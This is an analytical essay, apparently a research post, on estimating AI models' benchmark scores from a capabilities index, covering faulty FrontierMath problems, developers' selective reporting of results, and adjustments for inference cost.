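Scores on new benchmarks are even harder to predict. If every model scores near zero, all the data lie on the flat part of the S-curve, and Ho and colleagues think this makes the fitted difficulty too high. When OpenAI announced o3, no other model had passed 2% on FrontierMath, so the survey's organisers could not have got a useful estimate from the index.

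### Cotra's 85% at an index of 169

In a forecast published on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra gave a median of 169 for the highest ECI at the end of 2026, up from 154 at the time. She took a score of 169 to imply about 85% on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, but expected the real result to be nearer 80% because progress would probably slow towards the top.

Claude Fable 5 passed 85% at a much lower ability. It scored 87% in Epoch's tests, which The Decoder says used maximum reasoning effort, and Epoch's September data put its ability at 162, with an interval from 159 to 166. A logistic curve through Cotra's point and GPT-5's score of about 26% at an ability of 150 has a slope of 0.146. It predicts 69% for Fable 5, or 58–78% across the interval, well below the actual score.

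Much of the gap probably comes from faulty problems. Cotra's curve described the old version of FrontierMath, but Fable 5's score is from the corrected one. Epoch now estimates that 43% of the problems in the old Tiers 1–3 were faulty and treats 57% as the highest possible score on them. If so, no model could have scored 85% on the old version. Dividing GPT-5's 26% by 0.57 gives 46%, and a new curve through that point and Fable 5's result implies about 95% at an index of 169.

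GPT-6 Astra is the closest real test. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put its index at 166, and by November Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, put it at 169. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the corrected Tier 4. Fable 5 scored almost the same on Tier 4 as on Tiers 1–3, so GPT-6 Astra's score on the easier tiers is probably also well above 85%. Cotra's reading was therefore too low, mainly because Epoch had not yet corrected errors in the benchmark.

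An estimator could also use a subject-specific index. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an index of 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a six-point difference in the index can mean a score of 78% instead of 50%.

### Scores that are missing for a reason

Tests on hidden scores can use only published results. A developer may publish its good results and leave out the bad ones, and then the missing scores are lower than the published ones suggest.

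An example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose a developer runs ten benchmarks on which its model should average 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and publishes the best five scores. On average, the published scores will be about 57% and the unpublished ones 43%. An estimator who relies on the published scores will predict 57% for the missing ones, 14 points too high. If each benchmark has a slope of 0.1, the model's estimated index will be three points too high. Testing the method by hiding some of the published scores and predicting them would not reveal the bias, because all five come from the better half.

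Ho and colleagues looked for such a bias by estimating abilities separately from benchmarks that major AI companies report and from those they don't. Abilities estimated from the reported benchmarks were higher by 0.12 on the paper's own scale, or nearly three points on the current index. The difference was not statistically significant, since random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large. But three points would still raise a predicted score on ARC-AGI from 50% to 65%. They also counted a benchmark as reported if any of eight companies had ever published a score on it, so the test could not detect a company withholding one model's bad result.

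Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick results. It limits the effect by running its own tests and collecting scores from independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad results. Only 14 of the 59 benchmarks depend on developers' reports, and most of these are old. Cybench is one of the 14. Ho and colleagues note that most of its scores cluster near the bottom, so the index would have been a weak guide to o3's missing result.

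BenchPress is more exposed to this problem because it relies heavily on scores published by developers themselves. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that these scores may be too optimistic and that popular models on popular benchmarks are over-represented. The over-representation matters because standard methods for estimating missing scores assume that the scores are missing at random.

A missing result can be weak evidence of a low score. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that OpenAI reported no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may not have run the test, or the result may have been disappointing. It is reasonable to lower the predicted score somewhat when a company stops publishing a benchmark it used to report regularly, but not when it has never used the benchmark.

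### Adding a budget

The equation has no term for cost. Epoch takes a model's highest score on each benchmark across all effort settings, and *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that Epoch publishes one value per model, whatever the effort. BenchPress also keeps one setting per model, usually the one the developer emphasises. Both methods therefore predict something close to a headline score. They cannot give a cost-matched score, because they learn from scores obtained with very different budgets.

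A partial solution is to calculate a separate ability for each setting, as Epoch did in its earlier data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an ability of 138.1 without extended thinking and 142.5 with a thinking budget of 32,000 tokens. Its score on a set of mock AIME problems rose from 36% to 78%, and its FrontierMath score from 5% to 10%. If several of a model's scores are available at the same token limit, an estimator can use them to predict another score at that limit. The dollar cost can still vary under a fixed token limit, since a model may use all its tokens on a hard problem and only a few on an easy one.

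A simpler approach is to start with the index's prediction and adjust it for spending. For the released o3 on the old FrontierMath, an ability of 144.3 and a curve with a slope of 0.146 give a prediction of 13%. Epoch measured 10%, at a cost that was probably below $10 per problem. McFadyen and colleagues found that using ten times as many tokens raised scores by about 12 points on average, give or take 11. At up to $100 per problem, the estimate would therefore be about 25%, with a range of at least 14–36%. The survey's organisers thought people would need $1,000 per problem to reach 25%, so a score at that level would easily have met the cost condition.

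The close match with OpenAI's announced 25% is partly luck, because the range is so wide. The estimate also depends on GPT-5's score, which nobody had in December 2024. Even with that score, the adjustment for spending adds most of the uncertainty, so a measured score at a second budget would narrow the range more than a more precise index would.

The index can also help check a headline score. On the same curve, a score of 25% corresponds to an ability of about 150, the level of GPT-5, which OpenAI released eight months after announcing o3. Epoch's estimates for the released o3 are 144 in its earlier data and 147 in its September data. A gap like this is reason to suspect that the headline score came from an unusually large budget, an easier set of problems or a different model, all of which were possible for o3.

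An estimator who also has a separate estimate based on costs can average the two, giving more weight to the more precise one. Suppose the index, after adjustment to a human budget, gives 40% with a standard error of 10 points, and the cost calculation gives 30% with a standard error of 5. Weighting each by the inverse of its squared standard error gives 32%. This works only if the two estimates are independent, so the estimator should leave the disputed headline score out of the data used to calculate the model's ability, to avoid counting it twice.
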